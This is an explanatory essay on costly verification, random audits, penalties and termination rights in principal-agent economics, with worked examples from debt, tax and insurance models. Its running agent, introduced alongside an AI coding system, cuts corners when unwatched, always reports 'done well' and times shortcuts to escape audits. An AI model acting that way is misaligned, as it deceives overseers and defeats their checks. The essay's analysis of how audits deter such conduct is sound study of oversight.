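# Costly verification, random audits and the right to terminate an agent

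## Why the right to terminate is worth little without information

In economics, a principal is someone who gives work to another party, called the agent. Examples of principal and agent are shareholders and a chief executive, a bank and a borrower, and a company and the AI system that writes its code. The agent usually has private information, which means it knows things about the work that the principal does not, such as how carefully the agent worked and where it took shortcuts. A report is what the agent tells the principal about this information, and it may be false.

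The principal's most obvious protection is her termination right: her power to reject an output, end the relationship or withdraw the agent's access. She can often use it at will, but she has to know when to use it, and finding out may cost money. An audit is a paid check that reveals, perfectly or with some error, whether a report is true or an output is good. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) models a simple version of the problem. One party has a random income that it alone observes, and the other party learns the amount, without error, only if someone bears a verification cost. Models of this kind are called costly state verification models.

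Limited liability is a cap on what the principal can make the agent lose. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, model it as a lower bound on the agent's wage, which they justify by minimum-wage laws or the agent's limited wealth. They show that this bound has the same effect as letting the agent quit and take an outside job at that wage. Without such a cap, there would be little left to study, because a very rare audit backed by a ruinous fine would keep almost any agent honest.

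### A worked example

Suppose a principal passes a long stream of tasks to one agent. She gains 10 from a task done well and loses 50 from one done badly. On one task in ten, the agent can gain 10 by cutting corners, which spoils the output. Nobody is watching, so the agent does this whenever it can. The principal gets 0 for any output she rejects and, if she ends the relationship, 0 for every later task she would have assigned. An audit costs her 6 and, for now, is assumed to be always accurate.

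If she accepts everything, the average task brings her

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 9 − 5 = 4.

Every output looks the same to her, so she can only accept them all or reject them all. Accepting brings her 4 and rejecting brings her 0, so she accepts. Without the right to terminate, she would still accept everything and get 4, so the right is worth nothing to her given what she knows.

This depends on the error rate. If a share q of outputs is bad, the average task brings her 10(1 − q) − 50q, or 10 − 60q, which falls to zero at q = 1/6. She should therefore terminate only if more than one output in six (about 16.7 per cent) is bad. An error rate of one in ten is well below that threshold, so she carries on.

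Suppose next that someone told her, free of charge and without error, which outputs were bad. She would reject those and keep the rest, for an average of 0.9 × 10 = 9 per task. Perfect information is therefore worth 5 per task to her. She gains that 5 only if she has both the information and the right to terminate, because knowing which outputs were bad would save her nothing if she had to accept them all.

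Stanford's *Value-of-Information*, a teaching slide, gives the general rule from decision theory that information has no value if it will not change your decision. An audit that confirms what the principal was going to do anyway is therefore a waste of money. The slide also states that free information cannot make you worse off. This holds for a person deciding alone, but it can fail when an agent adjusts its behaviour to what the principal is going to learn and do.

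Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built a theory of organisations on the gap between holding a right and being able to use it. They separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model a principal and an agent choose among several projects that look identical until someone investigates. The principal learns the payoffs with probability E, at a cost that rises with E, and the agent learns them with probability e. If she is informed she picks her own favourite, worth B to her. If only the agent is informed, it recommends its own favourite, worth on average αB to her, where α measures how far their interests coincide. Before the cost of investigating, her expected payoff is

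E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B.

When E is zero, the principal's payoff is only e·α·B, the same as if she had signed the decision over to the agent. She can overrule the agent at any time but never does, because she fears picking something worse. Aghion and Tirole add that this happens in practice when a principal is responsible for too many activities. She has no time to learn about each, so she approves many projects she would have turned down if she had known more about them.

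### What the agent's own report is worth

She could ask the agent, who in the running example knows exactly which outputs are bad. Truthful reports would give her the full 5 a task at no cost. But admitting bad work leads to rejection, and perhaps to dismissal, while claiming good work leads to acceptance, so the agent says "done well" every time. Because the report is the same whether the work is good or bad, her estimate stays at one in ten and she goes on accepting everything.

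Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the principal can verify immediately and at no cost when the agent hands it over, from soft information, which is only a suggestion. An agent's report that a task was "done well" is soft, and an audit is a way of paying to make it hard. Townsend proves that without verification, the agent's payment to the principal must be constant, because an agent that nobody checks would always choose the smallest payment the contract allowed.

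Instead of auditing, the principal could pay the agent to be honest. Suppose she offers it 3 for admitting to a bad output. Cutting corners now brings the agent 13 instead of 10. An agent that did the work properly could also collect the 3 by calling good work bad, so to keep its reports honest she must pay at least 3 for good reports too.

Inderst and Müller (2009) analyze this problem for a board and a chief executive in *CEO Replacement under Private Information*. After being hired, the executive privately learns how good a match he is for the firm. The board would like to replace him if the match is poor, but he can always avoid replacement by hiding what he has learned. He leaves voluntarily only if his severance pay is at least what he expects to earn by staying. But severance pay also rewards an executive who shirked and then left. To keep him working, his expected pay when he stays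 has to exceed his severance by at least B/(1 − F), where B is what he gains by shirking and F is the chance of replacement. If B = 10 and the executive is replaced in one case out of five, the gap must be at least 12.5. This gap gives him a reason to stay even when the match is poor, so the board has to raise severance and ordinary pay together.

The severance comes entirely on top of what the executive must be paid to make him work. Without it, the board never replaces anyone, except possibly in the very worst case. If the board does offer severance, it weighs the cost against the benefit of better replacement decisions and ends up dismissing too few executives. Inderst and Müller call this information-based entrenchment.

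Private information can also lead a board to dismiss too many executives. In the model presented in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Information, Incentives, and CEO Replacement* (2019), the board gains from a policy of replacing the executive after poor performance, even though no available successor is better. The policy reduces what the board must pay an executive with an excellent project to admit that success will be easy. This is compatible with the result that private information protects the agent, because there the executive is hiding a poor match rather than an easy success. Whether the board dismisses too many or too few executives depends on which of these it is paying to discover.

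Levitt and Snyder go further and show that using the right to terminate can do damage. Their agent chooses how hard to work, then privately learns the project's chance of success and reports it. The principal then cancels the project or lets it run. If she has no power to cancel, she gets honest reports at no extra cost, because she pays by the final outcome and ignores the report, so the agent has no reason to lie. When she cancels a project, she never learns how it would have ended, and so loses evidence about how hard the agent worked. She also has to compensate the agent for the bonus it gives up.

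Suppose hard work costs the agent 3 and raises the average chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8. The smallest bonus for success that makes hard work worthwhile is then 3/0.3 = 10. If the agent later learns that the chance is only 0.2, it still expects 2 from letting the project run, so it will not report this bad news for less than 2. But a payment of 2 for bad news goes mostly to agents that did not work hard, since they have bad news more often, so the bonus must rise to restore the incentive to work hard.

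Levitt and Snyder conclude that the principal does best by committing, before work starts, to let some projects run even when she expects to lose money on them and would rather cancel. If she cannot commit to this, asking for early warnings may reduce the agent's effort so much that she chooses not to ask. An unused termination right is harmless in the simple running example, but in their model she would pay to have part of it removed.

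Some agents tell the truth without being paid to. *Timing Decisions in Organizations* (Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko, 2016) studies a principal who must choose when to act on the advice of an informed but biased agent. If the agent prefers to act later than the principal does, it often reveals everything it knows. Roughly, this is because by the time such an agent recommends acting, the principal already wants to act and cannot go back and act sooner. This would help with an agent that wants to delay an ending it will eventually favour. The agent in the running example never wants a bad output rejected, so its reports remain uninformative. Sun (2024) studies an intermediate case, in which an evaluator decides whether and when to fire an agent that can hide bad news at a cost. The agent hides the news if it gains enough by doing so, so the evaluator learns at least a little from its silence.

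The principal can also tie her right to terminate to an event instead of relying on the agent's word. Harris and Raviv (1990), in *Capital Structure and the Informational Role of Debt*, assume that managers withhold any information that might lead to their losing control, and argue that debt exists partly to address this problem. A default gives investors information and also lets creditors force liquidation. Many relationships have no such event, so the principal must pay for audits.

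### What an audit can do: catch, deter, estimate

An audit can catch a bad output before the principal accepts it. The prospect of an audit and a penalty can also deter the agent from doing bad work. And a set of audits lets the principal estimate the agent's error rate and decide whether to keep the agent. Arguments about whether auditing is worthwhile often go wrong by mixing up these three benefits, because each has to be calculated differently.

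Start with catching, and hold the agent's behaviour fixed. She audits each output with probability p, the audit probability. An audit finds a bad output one time in ten and saves her 50 when it does, so its expected benefit is 5 and its cost is 6. Her payoff per task changes by

p(5 − 6) = −p.

Auditing one output in ten lowers the principal's payoff from 4 to 3.9, and auditing every output lowers it to 3. Any auditing leaves her worse off than none. Even if the agent redid each rejected task properly and for free, the saving per bad output would be 60 and the expected benefit per audit 6, so she would only break even on each audit.

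Factory managers know this calculation from inspecting supplies. Baudin (2017) describes a tipping point proposed in 1986 by W. Edwards Deming, the quality-control statistician, which is the cost of inspecting one piece divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. Inspecting everything costs more than it saves if the share of defective pieces is below that figure, and saves more than it costs if the share is above it. Here the tipping point is 6/50, or 12 per cent, and the agent's error rate of 10 per cent is below it. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* calls this the all-or-none rule, because under its assumptions the cheapest policy is to inspect either every piece or none. The payoff in the formula above changes in a straight line with p, so the best p is at one end of its range. A spot check, which audits a small sample usually drawn at random, is therefore never the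 best policy if all it does is catch errors.

But supplied parts do not respond to inspection, and agents may. Suppose that auditing one task in ten, with some penalty for a bad result, is enough to stop all corner-cutting. (The lowest rate that achieves this depends on what the agent gains by cheating and what it stands to lose if caught.) Every output is now good, and she pays for an audit on a tenth of them:

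10 − 0.1 × 6 = 9.4.

That is more than the 4 she began with. It is also more than the 9 she would get if she had free and perfect information but the agent kept cutting corners, because rejecting a bad output only spares her the loss of 50, while deterrence gets her a good output worth 10 instead.

These audits never find anything wrong. A manager who judged them by how many problems they caught would cancel them as a waste, and the corner-cutting would come back. The audits are consistent with the rule about the value of information as long as we count the agent's decisions as well as the principal's, because they change how the agent chooses to work even though they change none of the principal's decisions about outputs.

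Even slight deterrence can make audits worthwhile. If she audits one task in ten and the error rate settles at q, her payoff is 9.4 − 55q, which equals 4 when q is about 9.8 per cent. The audits therefore break even if they prevent just one in 55 of the agent's lapses. Whether spot checks at this price are worthwhile depends almost entirely on how much they change the agent's behaviour, which cannot be calculated from the chance of catching an error.

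When a principal does not know her agent's error rate, estimating it helps her decide whether to dismiss the agent only if the result could change her decision. Suppose she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the agent spoils 5 per cent of its tasks and a 20 per cent chance that it spoils 30 per cent. The average is one in ten, so she expects 4 a task and keeps the agent. But an agent with the lower rate is worth 7 a task and one with the higher rate is worth −8. If she knew the rate, she would keep the agent only if it were the lower one, for an average of 0.8 × 7 = 5.6. Knowing is therefore worth 1.6 a task, or 1,600 over a thousand tasks, which would cover 266 audits at full price. The number of audits she needs depends on how large a sample it takes to tell the two rates apart. Now suppose she thinks rates of 5 per cent and 15 per cent are equally likely. The average is again one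 in ten, but both rates are below one in six, so she would keep the agent either way and the estimate would be worth nothing for that decision.

Some evidence from real boards suggests that information improves this decision. Cornelli, Kominek and Ljungqvist (2013), in *Monitoring managers*, had detailed data on what boards knew and decided at a large sample of private equity-backed firms. Gathering information helped these boards learn how able the chief executive was, and so avoid firing someone for bad luck. The boards relied much less on performance figures, the hard data on which earlier research had concentrated, than on softer information. The study also establishes a causal link between forced turnover and performance. These boards had strong incentives to get the decision right, so the result may not carry over to boards with less at stake.

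## Which reports to audit: every low report, or some at random

In the running example every report read "done well", so the principal could not use the reports to choose what to audit. A lender can, because a borrower who lies to reduce his repayment will claim that he earned less than he did. She can therefore concentrate her audits on reports of low earnings.

Suppose the lender puts up 30 for a project whose income is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100. Only the borrower sees the income. He owns nothing else, and limited liability means he can lose no more than that income. An audit costs the lender 5 and reveals the income exactly. Both care only about their average gain, and the lender accepts any contract that returns her 30 on average after audit costs. The project earns 50 on average, so the borrower keeps an average of 20 minus what the lender spends on audits, and his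 best contract is the one with the lowest average audit cost.

### Debt as the cheapest contract without random audits

Townsend's main results concern contracts that list which reports the lender will audit. She audits all of those and no others. The argument for debt starts from his finding that the borrower must pay the same amount, D, after every report that is not audited.

No audited report can cost him more than D, because a borrower who could afford D would make an unaudited report and pay D instead. (Townsend's borrower bears the cost of the audit himself, so there the payment and the audit cost together must come to less than D.)

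The lender has to audit every report below D. A borrower who earned less than D cannot pay D, and if the lender accepted a smaller payment without an audit, every borrower would claim to have earned that little. Auditing a report above D would cost her 5 and bring in nothing extra, because the borrower was going to pay D anyway.

When she audits, she takes everything. If she took less, she would have to raise D to make up for it, and more reports would then fall below D, leading to more audits.

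The result is a standard debt contract. The borrower either pays a fixed amount, the face value, or goes through a costly bankruptcy and loses whatever he has. Gale and Hellwig (1985) showed that this contract is optimal in a simple model of borrowing and lending.

To find the face value, note that the lender receives D with probability 1 − D/100. Otherwise she receives D/2 on average and pays 5 for an audit. She breaks even when

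D(1 − D/100) + (D/100)(D/2 − 5) = 30,

which simplifies to 0.95D − D²/200 = 30 and gives D = 40. She audits in 40 per cent of cases, at an average cost of 2, and the borrower is left with 18 on average.

Other contracts cost more. If the lender took only half the income of a borrower who could not pay in full, she would need a face value of 60. She would then audit 60 per cent of the time, and the borrower would keep 17 on average. If she took a fixed share of the income, as a shareholder does, the payment would vary with every report, so she would have to audit them all. She would need a 70 per cent share (0.7 × 50 − 5 = 30), and the borrower would keep 15 on average. Townsend uses this comparison to explain why closely held firms issue bonds, since outside shareholders would have to verify every claim about profits.

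A borrower who dislikes risk might still choose some leniency. Townsend's borrower dislikes risk, and when the audit cost is fixed and the other party is indifferent to risk, the best contract leaves him the same amount to live on whenever there is an audit. This looks more like insurance than a loan, because he pays a premium and files a claim only when his loss exceeds a deductible, so small losses never cause an audit.

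Audit costs also limit how much he can borrow. In the loan example, raising the face value above 95 costs the lender more in extra audits than it adds in repayments, and at 95 she collects only about 45.1 on average after audit costs. A project that needed 47 would find no lender, even though it earns 50 on average. Gale and Hellwig prove a related result, that investment falls below the efficient level whenever costly bankruptcy is possible.

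### Auditing only some of the low reports

Townsend also showed that a lender can do better by deciding some of her audits at random. The example here follows his argument, which used two possible incomes. The borrower's income is equally likely to be 20 or 80. The lender again needs 30 on average, an audit costs 5, and a borrower caught lying keeps nothing.

If she audits every low report, she collects 20 from a poor borrower and spends 5 on the audit. The payment H from a rich borrower must then satisfy

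0.5 × (20 − 5) + 0.5 × H = 30,

so H = 45. Her expected audit cost is 2.5 and the borrower averages 17.5.

The rich borrower keeps 35 if he is honest. If he claims to have earned 20, she is certain to audit him and he keeps nothing. This is a much stronger threat than she needs, so she can audit less often without making him lie. Suppose she audits a low report with probability p. A successful liar pays 20 and keeps 60, so the rich borrower stays honest as long as

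80 − H ≥ 60(1 − p).

She now breaks even at H = 40 + 5p. Substituting this into the condition gives 55p ≥ 20, or p ≥ 4/11. If she audits 4 low reports in 11, H falls to about 41.8 and her expected audit cost falls from 2.5 to about 0.9. The borrower's average rises to about 19.1. Part of the saving arises because auditing less lowers H, which leaves the honest rich borrower with more to lose, so she can audit even less.

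Townsend saw this as a serious limit on his own results about debt. But the same change does not work directly on the loan with a face value of 40. A borrower who earned exactly 40 keeps nothing if he is honest, so he loses nothing by claiming to have earned 39, and he gains if he escapes the audit. The lender can stop him only by always auditing that claim and every lower one. In the two-income case, nobody earned close to what he owed, and the one borrower with a reason to lie had about 38 to lose.

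Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, give a formula for this. Suppose everyone who can afford it owes the same amount t, and everyone else loses all he has. Let x be the highest possible income below t and x′ the next one up. The efficient policy is to audit every report below x with certainty and a report of x with probability

(t − x)/(x′ − x).

In the two-income case this is 21.8/60, which is 4/11 again. If the higher income were 42 instead of 80, the same payment would require her to audit about 99 per cent of low reports. The large saving in the two-income example therefore depends on the wide gap between the incomes. With a continuous range of incomes, a lender who wants to randomise must first give borrowers whose incomes are near the face value something they would lose if caught lying.

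### Refunds for honest reports

Border and Sobel found that the cheapest way to do that is to refund money to people whom an audit shows to be honest. In their model, a principal wants to extract wealth from an agent, and only the agent knows how much he has. The principal might be a tax authority, a manager collecting profits from a division, or a band of brigands demanding tribute from a village. She announces how much the agent must pay for each report, how likely she is to audit it, and how much she will take instead if she audits and finds it true. She can never take more than the agent has or refund more than he handed over.

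Their numerical example has three levels of wealth, and an audit costs 1. Half the agents have 1, a quarter have 2 and a quarter have 3. These are the terms that bring in the most money after audit costs:

| Reported wealth | Payment without an audit | Chance of an audit | Payment after an honest audit | Honest agent keeps, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 20% | 0 | 0.4 |
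| 3 | 2.2 | 0% | – | 0.8 |

An agent with 2 hands over everything and gets it all back one time in five, so he keeps 0.4 on average. If he claimed to have 1, he would escape the audit 40 per cent of the time and keep 1, which also averages 0.4. An agent with 3 keeps 0.8 on average whether he tells the truth, claims 2 or claims 1. Nobody gains by lying, and the principal nets 1.1 per agent.

Without random audits, she could charge everyone 1 and never audit, or demand either 2 or 3 and audit everyone who claimed to have less. Each of these three policies brings in 1, so the random scheme earns her 10 per cent more. In this example, the whole gain depends on the refund.

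The refund works because a liar can never collect it. Suppose an agent has wealth of 2 and the principal wants 1.6 from him on average. She could charge him 1.6 whether or not she audits him, or she could charge him 2, audit him one time in five, and refund it all when the audit confirms his report. An honest agent pays the same on average either way. But a richer agent who claims to have 2 loses everything if he is audited and pays 2 instead of 1.6 if he isn't, so the higher charge makes lying less attractive and lets the principal deter it with fewer audits. Border and Sobel show that under any efficient scheme each report meets at least one of three conditions: the unaudited payment takes all the agent's declared wealth, an honest agent pays nothing after an audit, or the principal never audits that report.

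One odd consequence is that honest people do not mind an audit and often hope for one.

The chance of an audit falls as reported wealth rises. The less an agent claims to have, the less he pays if the principal believes him, so she needs a higher chance of an audit to deter him from lying. Nobody gains by pretending to have the highest level of wealth, so she never audits that report. Townsend had guessed that audits should become rarer as reported income rises, and Border and Sobel proved it for risk-neutral agents.

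Border and Sobel argue that this policy does not amount to harassing the poor, because a low report triggers the audit, whatever the agent's true wealth. They add that a tax authority can apply the scheme separately within each occupation or neighbourhood, so that a surgeon who reports a clerk's income stands out among surgeons. They concede, however, that whenever the scheme involves any auditing, the poorest agents lose everything they have. These agents have no lower report to make, so the principal gains nothing by rewarding their honesty, and any extra money she takes from them lets her audit others less.

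Without the ban on paying agents more than they handed over, the example has no best scheme. The principal could audit a report of 2 only one time in a hundred and add a prize of 47.5 for honesty on top of the refund. She would net about 1.124, and rarer audits with bigger prizes would bring her closer and closer to 1.125. Border and Sobel rule out such prizes because at some point agents would stop believing they would be paid. Limited liability rules out the opposite scheme, a rare audit backed by a ruinous fine.

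Border and Sobel refer to Mookherjee and Png's work for the case of agents who dislike risk. Such agents still prefer to be audited when they are honest, for the same reason. But they dislike paying everything on one occasion and nothing on another, so the principal generally should not push the payments to these extremes. Border and Sobel's proof that audits become rarer as wealth rises does not carry over, although reports with higher payments are still audited less often.

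Insurers can also verify claims at random, as in Fagart and Picard's *Optimal Insurance Under Random Auditing* (1999). If the customer's dislike of a given gamble does not depend on how rich he is, the best policy in their model pays only for damage above a threshold. Above it, the insurer covers each extra unit of damage in full if it verifies the claim, and subtracts an additional deductible if it does not. The additional deductible shrinks towards zero as the damage becomes very large. If customers mind a given gamble less as they get richer, the more usual assumption, Fagart and Picard find that the insurer may do best to pay something on small claims as well, and that a larger loss need not always bring a larger payment.

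### The order in which to use refunds

The lender can also leave money with a borrower she did not audit, by charging him less than he reports. In *Tight Samurai Accountant* (Kattwinkel and Preusser, 2025), the borrower first hands over the full income he reports. The lender then audits or does not, and pays a refund that may differ between the two cases. The paper works out which of the two refunds she should use first.

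They answer that the lender should raise the refund for an audit that confirms the borrower's report to its limit before she pays any refund without an audit. A borrower who earned 60 and reports 30 can never collect the first refund, but he can collect the second if he isn't audited, so paying it encourages lying. For low reports, the audit refund is enough by itself. For higher reports, it reaches its limit, which is everything the borrower handed over plus any funds of the lender's own, and she then adds a refund for borrowers she did not audit.

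This order leads to a simple rule for how often to audit. Let R(x) be what the lender wants on average from an honest borrower who earned x, and let a be the chance that she audits a report of y. If she pays no refund without an audit, a liar who earned x and reports y loses y for certain and the remaining x − y if she audits him. To deter him she needs

y + a(x − y) ≥ R(x).

If she instead returns everything after an honest audit, all the revenue from honest reports of y comes from unaudited borrowers. The same liar then expects to lose R(y) + a·x, so she needs

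R(y) + a·x ≥ R(x).

The cheapest audit probability for a report of y is the smallest one that satisfies both conditions for every x above y. (This assumes that the lender adds no money of her own to the refunds.)

These conditions make it possible to improve on the loan with a face value of 40. Suppose that an honest borrower pays three quarters of his income on average, up to an income of about 59.3, and a flat 44.5 above that. The terms come out as follows:

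| Reported income | Chance of an audit | Payment without an audit | Payment after an honest audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 62% | 20 | 12 |
| 30 | 49% | 30 | 14.8 |
| 40 | 24% | 39.7 | 0 |
| 50 | 12% | 42.5 | 0 |
| 60 or more | 0% | 44.5 | – |

For reports between 30 and 40, the audit refund grows with the report until it equals the whole payment. From that point, the lender charges unaudited borrowers a little less than they report. She still gets her 30, but she audits only about 26 per cent of the time instead of 40 per cent, so her average audit cost falls from 2 to about 1.3. The borrower's average payoff rises from 18 to about 18.7. A better schedule might save more.

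Kattwinkel and Preusser also prove that an efficient scheme avoids random audits only if it collects exactly what a debt contract would, which is all of the borrower's income up to some face value and only the face value if income is higher. These results do not depend on how likely each income is, so a lender can rule out inefficient schemes before she knows much about her borrowers.

### When the number of audits is fixed

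So far the lender could buy as many audits as she liked at 5 each. A tax office or a regulator usually has a fixed staff and cannot hire more people when a month's reports look suspicious. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, study a principal who can audit a set number of agents for free but no more. In one of their examples, a regulator gives carbon permits to firms. The ideal number of permits for each firm depends on costs that only the firm knows, and every firm wants as many as it can get.

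Here the agent is tempted to ask for too much, so the principal audits high requests. For the same reason, a lender audits low reports, because a borrower is tempted to report too little.

In the best scheme, any firm can take a basic allowance without risking an audit. A firm that asks for more enters a pool from which the regulator draws firms to audit. An audited firm gets exactly what it asked for if its request was honest and nothing if it lied. An unaudited firm may get less than it asked for, so an honest firm again prefers to be audited. These reductions make up for the shortage of auditors.

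The regulator sets the audit chances and the reductions so that every exaggerated request within the pool is worth the same to a liar:

(chance of no audit) × (allowance without an audit) = basic allowance.

If one lie were worth less than the others, she would be auditing it more often, or cutting the allowance for that request more, than she needed to.

Brzustowski and Erlanson solve an example with two firms and one audit, in which each firm's ideal allowance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The basic allowance is about 0.16. By their formulas, a firm that asks for 0.5 has a 59 per cent chance of being audited and gets about 0.39 if it is not audited. For a firm that asks for 1, the figures are 82 per cent and about 0.89. The regulator audits a firm that asks for between about 0.20 and 0.36 only if the other firm has asked for less.

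A regulator with a fixed number of audits must sometimes choose at random, because two firms may both ask for a lot when she has only one auditor. She also leaves the auditor idle if nobody asks for more than the basic allowance, even though an audit would be free. One office with 100 audits for 200 firms can do better than 100 offices that each have one audit for two firms, because the proportion of firms making large requests varies less in a big group. Brzustowski and Erlanson show that as the group grows, the problem turns into the ordinary one in which every audit costs the same, and the regulator never audits the reserve requests.

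This large-group version also shows how much randomising helps. Brzustowski and Erlanson compare their scheme with the best deterministic one, which Halac and Yared had derived. With the losses and distribution from the two-firm example and a price of about 0.13 per audit, the conditions for both schemes imply that the deterministic one audits every request above 0.5, which is half of all firms. The random scheme audits about 37 per cent of firms and lowers the principal's total loss, including audit spending, by about 23 per cent.

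### Why real loans seldom use random audits

Banks do not choose at random which defaulting borrowers to investigate, which is odd if random audits are cheaper. The ordinary loan contract has a fixed payment and a bankruptcy procedure, as in the theory without random audits. Random audits do exist elsewhere. Townsend mentions income-tax audits, companies' checks on their own divisions, and government audits of banks, whose timing is partly random.

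The saving from random audits may be too small to matter. In *How Good Are Standard Debt Contracts?* (1993), Boyd and Smith accept that standard debt is usually not the best contract when complicated terms cost nothing to implement. The best contract may even have borrowers default when they could repay in full, much as a borrower who reports 50 in the table above still risks an audit. Boyd and Smith then calculate the loss from restricting everyone to standard debt, using realistic parameter values. The loss is "extremely small", so even modest costs of running a random scheme would make debt the better choice, or very nearly so.

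A small gain from random audits is plausible for loans, because randomising can save no more than the lender was already spending on audits. In the example with a face value of 40, two borrowers in five default, and the random scheme saves about 0.7 on a loan of 30. If only one borrower in fifty defaulted and each bankruptcy still cost 5, audits would cost just 0.1 per loan in total. The gain is much larger in the carbon-permit example because half the firms face an audit when the regulator cannot randomise. The finding about debt is therefore weak evidence against random audits where a principal has reason to doubt a large share of reports.

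Audits can also be wrong. *Disputes, debt, and equity* (Duncan and Nolan, 2019) allows for disputes over what the firm really earned and assumes that the entrepreneur dislikes risk. When the audit's findings are only weakly related to the true income, standard debt is the best contract, even if the lender can bind herself to audit at random. This is probably because random audits need a heavy penalty to deter people who expect to escape them, and an audit that wrongly finds fault with a true report would impose that penalty on an honest borrower. In the two-income example, audits were always right. A lender whose audits are often wrong should be much more reluctant to audit only 4 in 11 low reports and rely on taking everything from whoever fails one.

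Another explanation is that the lender may break her promise to refund an honest borrower, because she would rather keep the money once the audit is over.

A lender can also target its audits at reports that look suspicious. Picard (2025), in *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud*, surveys models in which an insurer verifies claims, either with certainty or at random, based partly on signs of fraud it has noticed. For a lender, a low report is itself such a sign, and a borrower's recent purchase of a yacht, if the lender knows of it, is a stronger one.

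## How often to audit when the penalty is limited

Random audits save money only when a liar has something to lose. How often a principal must audit depends on two amounts: what the agent gains from a lie that escapes notice, b, and what it loses if an audit exposes the lie, L. If she audits with probability p, lying brings the agent b with probability 1 − p and costs it L with probability p. It has no reason to lie as long as

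(1 − p)b ≤ pL,

so the lowest audit rate that deters it is

p = b/(b + L).

Townsend's rich borrower fits this formula, with b at about 21.8 and L at about 38.2.

For the agent that cuts corners in the running example, b is 10. L could be a fine, a deposit, or the future work that dismissal would cost it. Once nobody cuts corners, the principal's payoff is 10 − 6p per task:

| Agent's loss if caught (L) | Audit rate needed | Principal's payoff per task |
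|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4 |
| 5 | 67% | 6 |
| 40 | 20% | 8.8 |
| 90 | 10% | 9.4 |
| 990 | 1% | 9.94 |

An agent with nothing to lose stops cutting corners only if it is certain to be audited and the audit cancels its gain, so the principal must audit everything. That leaves her with 4, no better than if she never audited. When an audit costs 6, any penalty above zero makes auditing worthwhile, but if it cost 12, the penalty would have to exceed 10.

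Auditing below the rate needed to deter shortcuts is worse than not auditing at all. When L is 5, an agent audited on half its tasks still expects to gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 from each shortcut, so it takes them all. The audits catch some bad outputs but cost more than they save, so the principal's payoff falls from 4 to 3.5.

Suppose she can audit only a third of the tasks, half the share needed to deter shortcuts. If she spreads the audits evenly, they deter nothing and she gets about 3.7. She does better by announcing that she will audit two thirds of the tasks in odd-numbered weeks and none in even-numbered ones. She then gets 6 from half the work and 4 from the other half, an average of 5 with the same number of audits. This fails if the agent can move its shortcuts to the even weeks. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) mentions a tax version of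 this idea by Lando and Shavell, in which the authority audits taxpayers whose surnames begin with certain letters.

Deterrence jumps from none to full only because every shortcut is worth exactly 10. If their values ranged from 2 to 40, each increase in the audit rate would deter a few more shortcuts.

The formula also assumes that an agent loses its gain when an audit exposes it. In Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), offenders keep the gain and pay a penalty out of their wealth, so the required rate is b/L. When L is 90, this raises the rate only from 10 to 11 per cent. When L is 5, no audit rate is enough, because even an agent certain to pay the penalty comes out 5 ahead. Cancelling the agent's gain therefore matters most when the penalty is small.

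For taxes, Scotchmer and Slemrod (1988), in *Randomness in Tax Enforcement*, state the rule in terms of the fine rate, the fine per dollar of unpaid tax. Under-reporting is a fair bet when the audit probability is 1/(1 + fine rate). According to Polinsky and Shavell, the United States audited 1.7 per cent of individual returns in 1995, and the usual civil penalty was 20 per cent of the underpayment. Making under-reporting a fair bet would have required auditing 83 per cent of returns at that penalty, or a fine of about 58 times the unpaid tax at that audit rate. Polinsky and Shavell say that one would predict substantial tax avoidance from figures like these.

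### Rare audits and very large penalties

In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) asked how much a society should spend on catching offenders and how heavily it should punish them. He counted the harm from offences, the cost of police and courts, and the cost of punishments. An offender who cares only about averages responds to the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. The authorities can therefore halve the probability and double the punishment without changing the number of offences, and spend less on enforcement. They can repeat this, so the cheapest policy combines a probability close to zero with an enormous punishment.

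Becker made an exception for offenders who like risk. Judges often say that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and in his model this is true only of people who prefer risk. A small chance of a huge punishment appeals to them as a gamble, so the authorities usually do better with a moderate punishment and a higher chance of catching them.

In the running example, the benefit of heavier penalties shrinks quickly. Audits cost the principal 60/(10 + L) per task. Raising L from 5 to 90 saves her 3.4 per task, but raising it from 90 to 990 saves only 0.54, and any further increase saves less than 0.06. Even a weak objection to extreme penalties is therefore enough to rule them out. The principal has a much bigger problem when the agent has almost nothing to lose.

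Many agents can't pay a large penalty. Polinsky and Shavell show that the best fine for people who are indifferent to risk is everything the offender owns. They explain the use of prison partly by how little most criminals own, citing a finding that almost half of jail inmates in the United States had incomes under $600 in the month before their arrest. A company can't imprison a contractor who is unable to pay.

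When the penalty is capped, some temptations are too expensive to deter. Suppose one task in a thousand offers the agent 500 for cutting corners, and the principal can't tell which task it is. With the penalty L at 90, she would have to audit 85 per cent of tasks instead of 10 per cent to deter that temptation. The extra audits would cost about 4.5 per task and prevent an average loss of 0.06, so she should accept the occasional lapse. Polinsky and Shavell also find that public authorities should tolerate some offences they could prevent, although part of their reason is that society counts the offender's gain as well as the victim's harm.

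Using the maximum penalty for every offence can make the offences that still occur more harmful. Suppose the agent can take a small shortcut worth 10 or fake the whole output for a gain of 30. The principal audits 20 per cent of tasks and imposes a penalty of 90 for both offences. The shortcut has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10, while faking has an expected value of 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 90 = 6, so the agent fakes. If the principal cut the penalty for the shortcut to 9, its expected value would rise to 6.2 and the agent would take it instead, which does less harm. Economists call this marginal deterrence. But an agent that could only take the shortcut would now take it too, a conflict that Polinsky and Shavell recognise.

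She could escape the dilemma by auditing 25 per cent of tasks, which is enough to deter faking. At that rate, a penalty of 30 will deter the shortcut. Polinsky and Shavell point out more generally that a single inspection often reveals offences of every size, as when a traffic officer sees both littering and speeding. The inspection rate then has to be high enough to deter the worst offences, so a penalty below the maximum can deter minor ones.

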